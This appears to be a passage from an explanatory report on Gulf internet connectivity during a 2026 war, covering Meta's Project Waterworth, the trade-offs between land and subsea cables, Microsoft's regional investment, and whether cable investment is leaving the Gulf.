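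The Syrian state claims the damage was sabotage, but no public evidence supports this, so it could still have been an accident. The damage occurred a day after Washington and Tehran reached a deal, but that timing does not connect it to Iran.

The damaged cable runs to Egypt and is not part of the Saudi plan, but the new route would leave from the same short coastline. If losing one cable disrupts the whole country, Syria has little spare capacity to reroute other countries' traffic when the new cable fails. The transit business might pay for more capacity, and Cochrane expects better connections for Syria and Lebanon if the route goes ahead, but investors would have to accept the risk first.

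### Project Waterworth

Project Waterworth is a planned subsea cable that will connect the United States, Brazil, South Africa and India. It will be more than 50,000 km long and have 24 fibre pairs. Meta (2025) announced it a year before the war, so the project cannot be a response to the stoppage in the Gulf.

Meta has not published a full list of landings. IEEE ComSoc's *Meta to build $10 billion Subsea Cable* summarises earlier TechCrunch reporting that described a W-shaped path from the US east coast via South Africa to India, then via Australia to the US west coast. Meta's announcement mentions Brazil but not Australia. Some of the cable will lie as deep as 7,000 metres, far beyond the reach of anchors, and Meta plans extra burial in shallow water.

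The announcement gives no total capacity. If each pair carried as little as one on SeaMeWe-6 or as much as one on 2Africa's western trunk, the range would be:

24 pairs × 12.6 Tbps = 302 Tbps

24 pairs × 21 Tbps = 504 Tbps

Meta has described the cost only as "multi-billion dollar". TechCrunch reported that it could exceed $10 billion, which works out as:

$10 billion ÷ 50,000 km = $200,000 per km

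That is more than six times the figure for SeaMeWe-6. The extra fibre pairs would not explain the gap, so the $10 billion may be an upper limit or include more than the cable.

No part of the system appears to be in service. In October 2026, *Meta is building one of the world's biggest undersea cable networks* (LaForge, 2026) still described all of it in the future tense. The system could open by the end of the decade, according to Popular Science's *Meta spending billions on world’s longest subsea internet cable*.

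Waterworth could carry some of the traffic that uses cables in the Red Sea. Data between India and the United States could travel through the southern oceans instead of through Egypt and Europe. Traffic from India to Europe could use Waterworth as far as South Africa and then the western side of 2Africa, though that route is more than twice as long as the one through the Red Sea. African networks could also use Waterworth to reach India without Pearls, if they can get capacity.

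That condition matters because Meta will own all of Waterworth. LaForge reports that it will be only the third cable Meta owns alone. Until recently, groups of telecoms companies laid most intercontinental cables, and 2Africa belongs to that tradition, as Lehdonvirta and Mikelsaar (2025) point out in *What does Meta’s undersea cable plan mean for geopolitics?* The other members of the 2Africa consortium have rights to capacity on Pearls, but on Waterworth they would have to buy capacity from Meta or swap capacity with it.

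Waterworth does not replace any cable within the Gulf, because it has no known landings in the Gulf states, Oman or Pakistan. An operator in Kuwait could send data to Mumbai to join it, but the data would first have to leave the Gulf, and Kuwait needs help with that step. Pearls could also open well before 2030 if peace came soon.

East Africa could also bypass the Red Sea with an overland line to the continent's west coast. That line is under study, according to Cochrane, but it is at an even earlier stage than Waterworth.

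### How land and sea compare

| | Land route | Subsea cable |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Often dozens of fibre pairs or more, because amplifiers can use local power | Typically 8 to 16 pairs in new systems, and 24 in the largest |
| Price | More expensive to bury, with transit charges in each country | Usually cheaper per kilometre, with permit and landing costs |
| Borders | Three from Kuwait to the EU through Iraq; four from Qatar if the route stays on land | No land borders at sea, but permits from many coastal states |
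| Repair time | Often hours or days | About a month in good conditions; about five months off Yemen |
| Exposure to attack | Easy to reach with a digger; amplifier sites stand in the open | Harder to reach deliberately, but open to anchors, mines and attacks on repair ships |

A land cable with 48 fibre pairs could carry more than any system now planned for the Gulf, but a foreign operator usually leases only a few of those pairs. Its capacity is limited to what the local owner will sell.

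Burying a new cable on land probably does cost more than laying one at sea, as Cochrane says, but Ooredoo avoids much of the digging by leasing fibre from iQ Networks. Its costs will depend more on what Iraq, Turkey and the countries beyond them charge, and any of them can raise its price when a contract ends. A long lease like GBI's delays such increases.

The best argument for land routes is that they are faster to repair. A long land route that broke ten times a year and took 12 hours to repair each time would be down for five days a year. A subsea cable that broke only once every three years, but was out for 35 days each time, as FALCON was off Egypt in 2020, would be down for an average of almost 12 days a year.

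Land: 10 × 12 hours = 5 days lost a year

Sea: 35 days ÷ 3 = about 12 days lost a year

The frequencies are invented, but they show why operators can accept a route that breaks 30 times as often. If each repair involved a five-month wait, as happened off Yemen, the subsea cable would be out of service for about 50 days a year.

Repair crews need safe access on land as well as at sea, so the comparison changes if armed groups keep them away from a land line or cut it again as soon as it works. A Gulf state therefore gains most from having both kinds of route, because a drifting tanker and a saboteur in Basra are unlikely to cut both on the same day. Replacing every subsea cable with fibre through Iraq would still leave the state with one weak point.

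### Microsoft's plan

The Straits Times reported in October that Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on subsea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030. The newspaper did not give a route, supplier or capacity. That is less than SubCom's $600 million contract for SeaMeWe-6, so Microsoft is more likely to buy fibre or shares in several systems than to build a large cable alone. It already owns part of SeaMeWe-6.

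The $400 million appears to be part of a larger programme. Microsoft intends to invest over $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) reports that the plan includes more cables at sea and on land as backups. If the $400 million is included in the total, about 4% of the investment goes to connections.

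Most of the $10 billion predates the war. It includes $7.9 billion for the UAE that Microsoft announced in 2025, as TMTPost's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* reported, and it covers running costs as well as construction:

$10 billion − $7.9 billion = $2.1 billion

Even the remaining $2.1 billion or so may include older plans. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) quotes a senior executive describing Microsoft as "sustaining all the investments we planned". The announcement is stronger evidence that Microsoft is staying in the Gulf than that the war has led it to spend more.

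### Whether investment is leaving the region

The agreements companies have signed since February mostly suggest that the war is not driving cable investment away from the Gulf. If it were, companies would likely be cancelling Gulf projects or signing agreements for replacements elsewhere. Warner writes, however, that the war called the Gulf's technology ambitions into question.

| Date in 2026 | Signed agreement | Status |
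|---|---|---|
| April | du will land SING at Kalba, outside the strait | Cable due in 2030 |
| May | du will land FIG in the UAE | Subsea construction delayed |
| By June | GBI leases fibre across Iraq | Paid for at least in part; route commissioned in November |
| September | Ooredoo may send traffic across Iraq | No published price or date |
| October | Ooredoo will use iQ Networks' dark fibre | Waiting for official approvals |
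| November | e& and Alliance Networks may send traffic across Iraq | No published terms |

Some of these agreements are firmer than others. GBI's agreement produced revenue for Iraq and a route that is in service. A landing or transit agreement can cost little until construction starts, and Ooredoo could still drop its Iraqi plans if the approvals never came.

Microsoft's $400 million, the Saudi route through Syria and the budget for WorldLink, which its backers announced before the war, are statements of intent. Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar were putting billions into alternative routes by land and sea. Those routes include FIG, whose subsea section still cannot go ahead, so planned spending may be well ahead of construction.

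Meta's latest cable is also poor evidence of an exodus from the Gulf. In September it announced Petal, a cable of about 6,900 km from the United States to France that is due in 2029 and will carry a petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. LaForge connects Meta's cable building to the demand for data from AI. Petal crosses the Atlantic, so it serves a different purpose from Pearls, and Meta has not suggested that it diverted money from the Gulf to pay for it.

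Investment seems to be moving within the region, from the seabed to land and from the Gulf coast to landings outside the strait. The amount can't be calculated because most of the contracts have no public price. Companies also announce new projects more readily than decisions not to build, so public agreements probably make investment in the region look stronger than it is. A new contract to lay cable inside the Gulf would be much better evidence of confidence than another transit agreement, but no such cable contract appears to have been signed since the war began.
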